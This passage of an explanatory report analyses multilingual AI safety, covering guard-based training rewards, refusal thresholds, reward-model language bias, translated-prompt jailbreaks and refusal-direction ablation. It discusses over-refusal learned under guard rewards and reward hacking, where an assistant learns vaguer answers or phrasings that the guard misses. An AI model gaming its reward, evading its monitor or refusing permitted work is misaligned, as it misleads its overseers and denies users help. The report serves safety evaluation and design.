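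- otherwise, it is the helpfulness score.

The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The team didn't use Qwen3Guard to grade it, because the assistant might have learned to exploit that guard. Instead, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a large general model, each judged whether the answers were safe. The table also includes four tests of general ability, and all figures are percentages:

| | Direct: original | Guard-only | Hybrid | Reasoning: original | Guard-only | Hybrid |
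|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat quality) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
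| GPQA (science) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the assistant learned to refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the version that answers directly refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

The hybrid reward made the assistant much safer, and it refused less often than before training. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, so the drop in refusals doesn't show that the reward fixed over-refusal. The reward penalises refusals even of harmful prompts, so the assistant learned to give answers that count as neither unsafe nor refusals, such as a warning or a safer suggestion. A separate refusal rate for the harmless prompts would show whether ordinary users benefited.

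General ability may have declined slightly. In reasoning mode, the hybrid version lost 4.7 points on the science test and 2.1 on mathematics, although the report says this version retains high general capability. Chat quality improved in both modes.

The team reports results only in English. A developer could easily use the same reward in Hindi or Thai, but this experiment doesn't show what effect it would have.

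### When refusing pays

A simpler reward makes the risk easier to see:

reward = guard's verdict (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) + w × helpfulness

Here w sets how much helpfulness counts. Suppose the assistant gets a harmless question, and the guard would flag a helpful answer with probability F. Answering earns 1 − F on average for safety, while refusing earns 1, assuming that the guard never flags a refusal. But refusing also loses helpfulness L, which costs w × L. Refusing therefore pays when

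F > w × L

With w = 0.5 and L = 0.6, the limit is 30%. If the guard flags 5% of harmless answers in English and 40% in Hindi, training rewards helpful answers in English and refusals in Hindi.

Real guards come close to this limit. In Tasawong and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 flagged 29.5% of safe responses in Tamil. Error rates also vary by topic, so an average just under the limit could hide a much higher rate for medical questions, which the assistant would then learn to refuse.

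Raising w makes refusals less attractive, but it also affects harmful prompts. There, the chance that the guard flags a helpful answer is its recall, R. The assistant learns to refuse only if R is above the same limit, so the reward works properly only when

F < w × L < R

If L is 0.6 in every language, any w between about 0.08 and 1.5 works in English, where F is 5% and R is 90%. In Hindi, where F is 40% and R is 70%, w must be between 0.67 and 1.17. A w of 0.8 works for both. But if the guard catches only 35% of harmful answers in a third language, w must be below 0.58 there, which is too low for Hindi, so no single value works for all three.

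The Qwen Team's hybrid reward has a limit too. An unflagged answer earns its helpfulness score s, a flagged one earns −10 and a refusal −5 (if their helpfulness scores are no lower than that). Refusing a harmless question pays when

F > (s + 5) / (s + 10)

For an answer with a helpfulness score of 0, that is 50%. The penalty for refusing therefore works despite quite a few false positives, but not at the rates some guards have in their worst languages.

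Even below the limit, the assistant can earn more reward by giving vaguer answers. Suppose the guard flags a full answer 25% of the time and a vaguer one only 5% of the time, but the vaguer answer scores 0.2 lower on helpfulness. With w = 0.5, the vaguer answer gains 0.20 for safety and loses 0.10 for helpfulness. It earns more than either the full answer or a refusal, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal the shift to vaguer answers.

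Safety training seems to reduce the helpfulness of existing assistants more in other languages than in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four assistants with versions of the same models altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The prompts were harmless questions that look risky, in English and five other languages. A judge model picked the more helpful answer in each pair, and the altered version's share of wins measured how much helpfulness was lost to safety training.

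This loss was generally larger in languages other than English. On the hardest prompts, refusals explained most of the difference. On the other two sets, the aligned and altered versions refused at similar rates in most cases, but the judge often preferred the altered version's answers, mainly because they were more complete and practical. The study covers safety training in general, so it doesn't show that guard rewards caused the loss, but such rewards would encourage vaguer answers.

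### Helpfulness scores vary by language too

The other part of a hybrid reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to score answers by quality. *mR3* (2025) describes research on multilingual reward models as very limited and notes that existing ones perform worse outside English.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models and four general models used as judges on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Professionals had translated the text from English into the other languages. Both kinds of model tended to give higher scores in languages with less web text. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom.

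Most tests of reward models miss this because they only check whether the model ranks the better of two answers higher. One reward model did so for 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with a single cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One answer that agreed with the premise of "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

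A constant bonus for Hindi wouldn't change L under the simple reward above, because it raises the scores of the helpful answer and the refusal equally. It does matter when the reward has fixed penalties. If a reward model scored every Hindi answer 2 points higher under the Qwen Team's formula, the limit for an answer that would have scored 0 would rise from 50% to 58%. The assistant would refuse fewer harmless questions, but the guard would have to catch more than 58% of harmful answers, instead of 50%, before refusing scored better than giving them.

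The spread of scores also varies by language, which affects even the simple reward. If the difference in helpfulness between an answer and a refusal is 0.3 in Hindi instead of 0.6, the limit falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that an assistant could get a higher reward just by switching to a language that the reward model scores higher. They didn't test this by training an assistant. A developer could prevent the simplest version of this problem by rejecting answers in the wrong language.

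Subtracting a separate constant from each language's scores reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. This method can't correct differences in the spread of scores, and it depends on identifying the language. When the researchers put English wording around Hindi content, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to the mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

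Developers can also use a model's dominant language as the standard for its other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes MPO, a method that trains a model so that the gap in reward between safe and unsafe answers in other languages matches the gap in its dominant language. MPO relies less on absolute scores in each language, but developers still need matching safe and unsafe answers in all of them.

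### Learning to satisfy the guard

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in how it is measured, without doing what the developer wanted. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives the example of programming models that alter the tests their code has to pass. If a guard provides the reward, an assistant could learn to phrase harmful answers in ways the guard misses. This can happen without intent, because training reinforces any harmful answer that the guard labels "safe". The risk is greatest in languages where the guard misses the most.

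The Qwen experiment contains a possible sign that the assistant learned to avoid what guard models detect. In direct mode, hybrid training cut the share of answers that WildGuard classified as unsafe from 35.3% to 1.9%, a fall of 95%. The share that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, or 74%. If the assistant had learned to avoid detection, a different guard would probably overstate the improvement in this way. But Qwen3-235B may have a stricter policy, and the answers it still flags may be borderline. People would have to read those answers to find out which explanation is right.

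Training against several guards makes a shared loophole less likely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a more general method, which trains against a set of plausible rewards. A simple version for guards would reward an answer only if every guard labels it safe, but this would also combine the guards' false positives. Two guards that each flag 20% of harmless Hindi answers would together flag 36% if their errors were independent. With the 0.30 limit, that is enough to make refusing more rewarding than answering.

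### Training and filtering with the same guard

A guard that helped train an assistant is less useful as its filter. Suppose an assistant gives 200 harmful answers to a set of attacks, and the guard detects 180 of them. Training with the guard as the reward then eliminates 95% of the kinds of answer it detects and none of the kinds it misses:

| | Harmful answers | Caught by the filter | Reach the user |
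|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training, guard as filter | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Trained and filtered with the same guard | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| Trained with it, filtered with an independent guard of equal recall | 29 | 26 | 3 |

Training removes 171 harmful answers, but the guard would have blocked all of them anyway. The guard's recall on the remaining harmful answers is 31%, down from 90% before training, although the guard hasn't changed. In practice, safety training usually also reduces some kinds of harm that the guard misses, so using the same guard for training and filtering would work better than this. It would work worse if the assistant learned to give harmful answers that the guard doesn't detect.

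Using the same guard for training and for filtering outputs can also hide over-blocking. If the guard flags too many harmless Hindi answers, training teaches the assistant to refuse or give vague answers. The filter then has little to flag, so its logged false positive rate in Hindi is low even though users get worse answers. To notice the problem, the operator would have to test the assistant's answers to harmless Hindi questions.

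A second guard helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first guard's. Two guards may have been trained on the same translated data or on labels from the same models, and both may be weak in the same languages. Before pairing them, an operator can run both on harmful answers labelled by native speakers and count how many of the first guard's misses the second catches in each language.

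## Filters compared with better safety training

An operator who finds too many harmful answers in Bengali can improve the guard or the assistant's own safety training. The guard and the assistant can fail on the same prompts, so comparing their separate error rates isn't enough to choose between the two improvements.

### The case for each

A guard is easier to change than the assistant it protects. If a new slang word for a drug spreads in Vietnamese, the guard's developer can add examples and retrain a classifier with fewer than a billion parameters. Retraining the assistant usually costs more and can damage unrelated abilities. One guard can also serve several assistants, including closed models that the operator can't retrain.

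Guards are also easier to audit, because an auditor can run one by itself and compare each verdict with the written policy. Astroware tracks its training data by policy subcategory, which helps a reviewer trace a cluster of errors to one part of the policy. But *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the guard as a first layer, for use alongside the assistant's own training, limits on the assistant's tools, and human review.

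Safety training lets the assistant do more than pass or block a request. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs a warning, and a well-trained assistant can give one without explaining how to produce toxic gas on purpose. It can also ask what the user is trying to do.

An assistant can use the conversation to judge a request, but a long conversation can also make it less likely to refuse. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) found that the share of unsafe answers rose with each turn when users gradually revealed a harmful aim. A guard that reads only the latest answer might be less susceptible to this, but it would miss harm that depends on earlier turns.

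Training has another advantage in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can leave out the guard, but they can't avoid the training without editing the model. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, made such an edit to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant whose refusals depend heavily on one direction in its internal vectors. The model failed to refuse 24% of harmful Belarusian prompts before the direction found with English prompts was removed, and 99% afterwards.

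### How large is the assistant's own gap?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages and got past a widely used assistant's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

Some later tests found much smaller gaps between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Because the English sample is small, the true English rate could be as high as 4%.

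Models can still refuse far fewer harmful prompts in languages with little training text than in English. Before any editing, Ivanova's Qwen model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures overstate the harm, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. In Belarusian, only about 16% of the attacks counted as successful. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 35% to 55% in West African languages, but the test used only 14 prompts.

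Neuwinger and colleagues tested several open assistants on harmful prompts in up to 60 languages. The table shows the share that each assistant answered harmfully, along with its refusals of similar but harmless prompts:

| Assistant | Original English (%) | Translated (%) | Adapted to local culture (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
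| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Someone who tested only in English would choose Olmo over Gemma, although Olmo gives three times as many harmful answers as Gemma to translated prompts. Llama does worst in English. The translated versions also replace the harmful details of the original prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

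Adapting the prompts to local culture usually lowered the failure rate but exposed different failures. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the harmful details, local and generic versions elicited harmful behaviours about equally often, but fewer than half of those behaviours were the same. A test that uses only translated prompts would therefore miss some of the harmful behaviours that local users can elicit from the assistant.

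### When English is the weakest language

Model families other than Llama can also do worse in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is one model with particular settings for the randomness of its output. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers in total.

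GPT-5.2 labeled the answers safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% to 97% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model, similar to those used for school exams, to separate the assistant's ability from the difficulty of the prompt and the language:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the assistant's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. The difficulty terms are β for the prompt in English, γ for the language overall, and τ for any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer assistants from less safe ones.

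In 22 of the 61 configurations, the assistant was more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rates were only about 3%, so its greater vulnerability in English matters less in practice.

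The 22 cases aren't independent, since the same model appears under several settings and most of them are Grok. But the pattern also appeared on XSafety in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight from the GPT family that hadn't shown it on MultiJail.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali simply because it didn't understand the questions. Only 2.2% of its answers showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers don't know what causes the reversal, but one possibility is that companies have different priorities in their safety training.

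Bad translations explain little of the overall gap but do explain some extreme cases. For example, a prompt about how to hot-wire a car was translated as a question about warming up a car. Native speakers checked translations in three languages and found notable problems in about 11% of them.

Answers to the same prompt were also less consistent in low-resource languages, which helps an attacker who tries repeatedly. If an assistant answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, independently on each try, ten tries have about a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A prompt guard that reliably flags the wording would block all ten.

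### Refusal signals in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined whether harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili activate the same internal signal as harmful English prompts in open assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They first averaged a model's vectors for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is the English refusal direction, r. They did the same in each African language to get a vector d, then calculated how much of the English signal it retains:

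retained signal = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%

At 100%, a harmful Twi prompt would move the model as far along the English refusal direction as a harmful English prompt does. At 0%, it would not move the model along that direction at all.

For direct translations, the retained signal was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main problem.

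The paper's evidence linking this signal to the assistant's behaviour is weaker. Oppong and colleagues calculated an average probability of only about 1% that the models would produce standard refusal phrases. The published results by language don't include English for comparison, and an assistant can refuse in other words. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model, yet its refusal probability was 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. If the signal closely controlled refusals, Hausa's refusal probability shouldn't be so much higher.

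The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Models also split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort the measurements. But in at least one case, Mistral gave a fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so a failure to understand the language can't explain every failure.

These findings don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. One study measured the answers of large commercial models, and the other measured internal signals in small open ones. Swahili is the only African language in both studies. An operator can't assume that an assistant is safest in English, or that English safety training will carry over to Twi.

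### What gets past both layers

When an operator uses both layers, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the assistant produces it and the guard misses it:

harm delivered = assistant's failure rate × guard's miss rate on those same failures

If the assistant answers 20% of harmful prompts and the guard misses 30% of those cases, 6% of harmful prompts succeed. If both tend to fail on the same slang, and the guard misses 50% of those cases instead, 10% succeed.

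The guard's ordinary miss rate is therefore the wrong number to use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that the assistant and the filter both have to recognise harm in the language of the input.

In Kabir and colleagues' Bangla tests, PolyGuard cut the assistants' compliance with harmful and severe requests from 36% to 19%. It therefore let through about 53% of the requests that the assistants would have answered, compared with 33% of all unsafe prompts. At the 33% rate, compliance would have fallen to 12%. The comparison is approximate because the 33% also covers insults.

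Halving either factor halves the harm delivered, so the choice depends mainly on cost and false positives. Suppose the assistant refuses a share r of harmless requests and the guard wrongly flags a share F. If their errors are independent,

harmless requests lost = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − F)

Overlapping errors make the guard less useful on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, overlap helps, because a guard that flags only requests the assistant would have refused anyway doesn't block any additional answers.

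The next table uses invented figures. At the start, the assistant answers 20% of harmful prompts and refuses 5% of harmless ones. The guard misses half of the harmful prompts that the assistant answers and flags 5% of harmless prompts. Training reduces the share of harmful prompts the assistant answers to 10% but raises its refusals of harmless prompts to 10%. Making the guard stricter reduces its miss rate to 25% but raises the share of harmless prompts it flags to 12%.

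| | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless requests lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 9.75% |
| Better-trained assistant | 5% | 14.5% |
| Stricter guard | 5% | 16.4% |

If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, either better safety training or a stricter guard prevents five harmful answers. With the training, the model refuses about 470 more harmless requests, while the stricter guard blocks about 660 more. Losing roughly 100 legitimate answers for each harmful one prevented may be acceptable when the harmful answers are weapons instructions, but probably not when they are insults.

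### What training would have to beat

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data, then trained them further on preferred and rejected versions of their own answers. The table compares each assistant before and after this training on prompts in up to 60 languages. The maths column shows results on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The first gives the share of the original assistant's harmful answers that a guard would have to catch to match the training, and the second gives the false positive rate at which that guard would block as many harmless requests as the training caused the assistant to refuse.

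| Assistant | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Maths score (%) | Guard recall needed | Break-even false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 | 86% | None |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 | 43% | None |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 | 87% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 | 87% | 0.8% |

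For the Apertus models, training reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, which adding a guard can't do. For Olmo, a guard could flag up to 18% of harmless prompts and still burden users less than the training did. For Llama, almost any guard would block more harmless prompts than the training did, but the training lowered its maths score by 15 points, while a guard leaves maths ability intact. The researchers suggest that better general training data might avoid some of that loss.

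The training also helped in languages it hadn't included, with gains close to those in the training languages. This is encouraging for languages with no safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages, and a model may learn a more general rule from that many than from English alone. That may be why the gains carried over better than the weak refusal signals in Twi and Hausa might suggest.

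Other parts of the study are less favourable to training. The same process generated the prompts in the table and the training data, although from different starting examples. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, an outside test of toxic output, two of the four assistants improved and two got slightly worse. Before this extra training, Apertus 1.5 answered 1.8% of locally adapted harmful prompts, but 24.6% when the researchers wrapped them in jailbreaks. A guard could still add a lot of protection against such prompts, provided it has learned to recognise jailbreaks in the user's language.

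### The experiment that would compare them

These studies mostly change one layer at a time. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, which tests attacks and defences on six assistants in ten languages. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* compares several remedies on small open models in English and Italian. Prompt instructions generally helped, but fine-tuning had inconsistent effects, and training on both languages repeatedly did worse than the other remedies.

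Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built for its own assistant, would be an obvious subject for a test of what a filter adds in each language. Anthropic generated their training data from written rules, a method Astroware adopted for HaloGuard. *HaloGuard 1.0* credits this method with improving resistance to jailbreaks, but describes the classifiers as a closed system with no released weights. Outside researchers therefore can't run them separately from the assistant on Hindi or Hausa prompts.

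Researchers could use open models to compare four systems: the original assistant, the original with a guard, a retrained assistant, and the retrained assistant with the same guard. They would need the same prompts in each language, including harmless ones, and native speakers to judge the answers. The guard's training data should be unrelated to the assistant's.

The most useful result would be the guard's miss rate on the failures that remain after training. Suppose training cuts the assistant's failure rate from 10% to 1.4%, and the guard misses 30% of the original failures. If it also missed 30% of the remaining failures, about 0.4% of harmful prompts would succeed. But training may remove the obvious failures first, and if the guard missed 60% of the rest, about 0.8% of harmful prompts would succeed.

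Estimating how often the guard misses failures would take many harmful prompts. At a failure rate of 1.4%, 1,000 prompts produce only about 14 failures, which is too few. About 10,000 prompts per language would produce about 140.

The judges should also distinguish refusals from unusable answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that a harmless response could be a genuine refusal, an excuse about language difficulties or an unusable answer. Only a genuine refusal shows that the assistant detected the harm. If a later version of the assistant handles the language better, it may give harmful answers in place of the excuses and unusable answers.

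Few researchers study these questions in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, found that even Mandarin Chinese had about a tenth as much safety research as English.

### Three operators

A large provider can change both the assistant and the guard, and has enough traffic to measure how well each works in many languages. Where the assistant fails often, the provider should usually start with training, because a trained assistant can still help with the safe part of a request. A guard is then most useful for severe harms, where even a few missed cases are serious, and for new attacks that the provider can't leave until the next round of training.

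Testing in each language takes more than translating an English test, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Providers whose assistants use tools also need to check more than the final answer. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, ten models agreed to use a web-retrieval tool for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in other languages. A response guard would act only after the assistant had fetched the material.

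A small firm using an open model may improve safety most by switching to a different model. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Apertus 70B answered 13.0% of translated harmful prompts and Qwen3.5 27B answered 0.4%, while the two refused harmless prompts at similar rates. A guard would have to catch 97% of Apertus's harmful answers to match Qwen's rate. These figures are averages across up to 60 languages, so the firm should still test the ones its customers use.

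After that, the firm can try adding safety instructions to the prompt and using an existing guard. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the assistant already refuses too many harmless questions, since a guard can only add to those refusals. After fine-tuning, the firm would have to check maths and other skills as well as safety.

A public body serving speakers of a low-resource language, such as a health ministry that wants an assistant in Twi, may find that neither filters nor safety training work well enough. Native speakers who read the models' Twi answers for Oppong and colleagues found repetition, copied prompts and, from one model, unexpected Bible verses. An assistant with these faults isn't ready for patients, even if it rarely gives harmful instructions.

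Azime and colleagues warn that off-target answers can be mistaken for refusals, and *TukaBench* (2026) counts them separately. In its tests, assistants often refused harmless prompts at a rate near 50% overall, and the rate didn't clearly differ between African languages and English. The difference in off-target answers was clearer, with harmless prompts in African languages leading to more of them. A guard that blocks more text wouldn't help with either the refusals or the off-target answers.

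The ministry could reduce the demands on both layers by limiting the assistant to a small set of approved health topics and sending other questions to staff. It could also pay Twi speakers to write and label harmful and harmless questions. It could use these examples first to train a small guard, which takes less computing than retraining the assistant, and later to help train the assistant. It should set some of the examples aside to test both the guard and the assistant.

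Editing the assistant's internal signals might help where labelled data is scarce. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a way to apply the English refusal direction for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa while the assistant is running, without retraining it. Ivanova's results suggest that the benefit can be limited. Qwen failed to refuse 92% of harmful Tajik prompts before the English direction was added and 43% afterwards, which is still far too many. The change could also make the assistant refuse more harmless questions, so the ministry would have to test those too.

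Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that adjusting a model after its main training isn't enough by itself. They report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while the ability to follow instructions falls by 20 percentage points. A guard can reduce the harmful output, but it can't make the model better at following instructions. If the ministry's assistant can't give reliable health advice in Twi, staff should answer those questions until it can.
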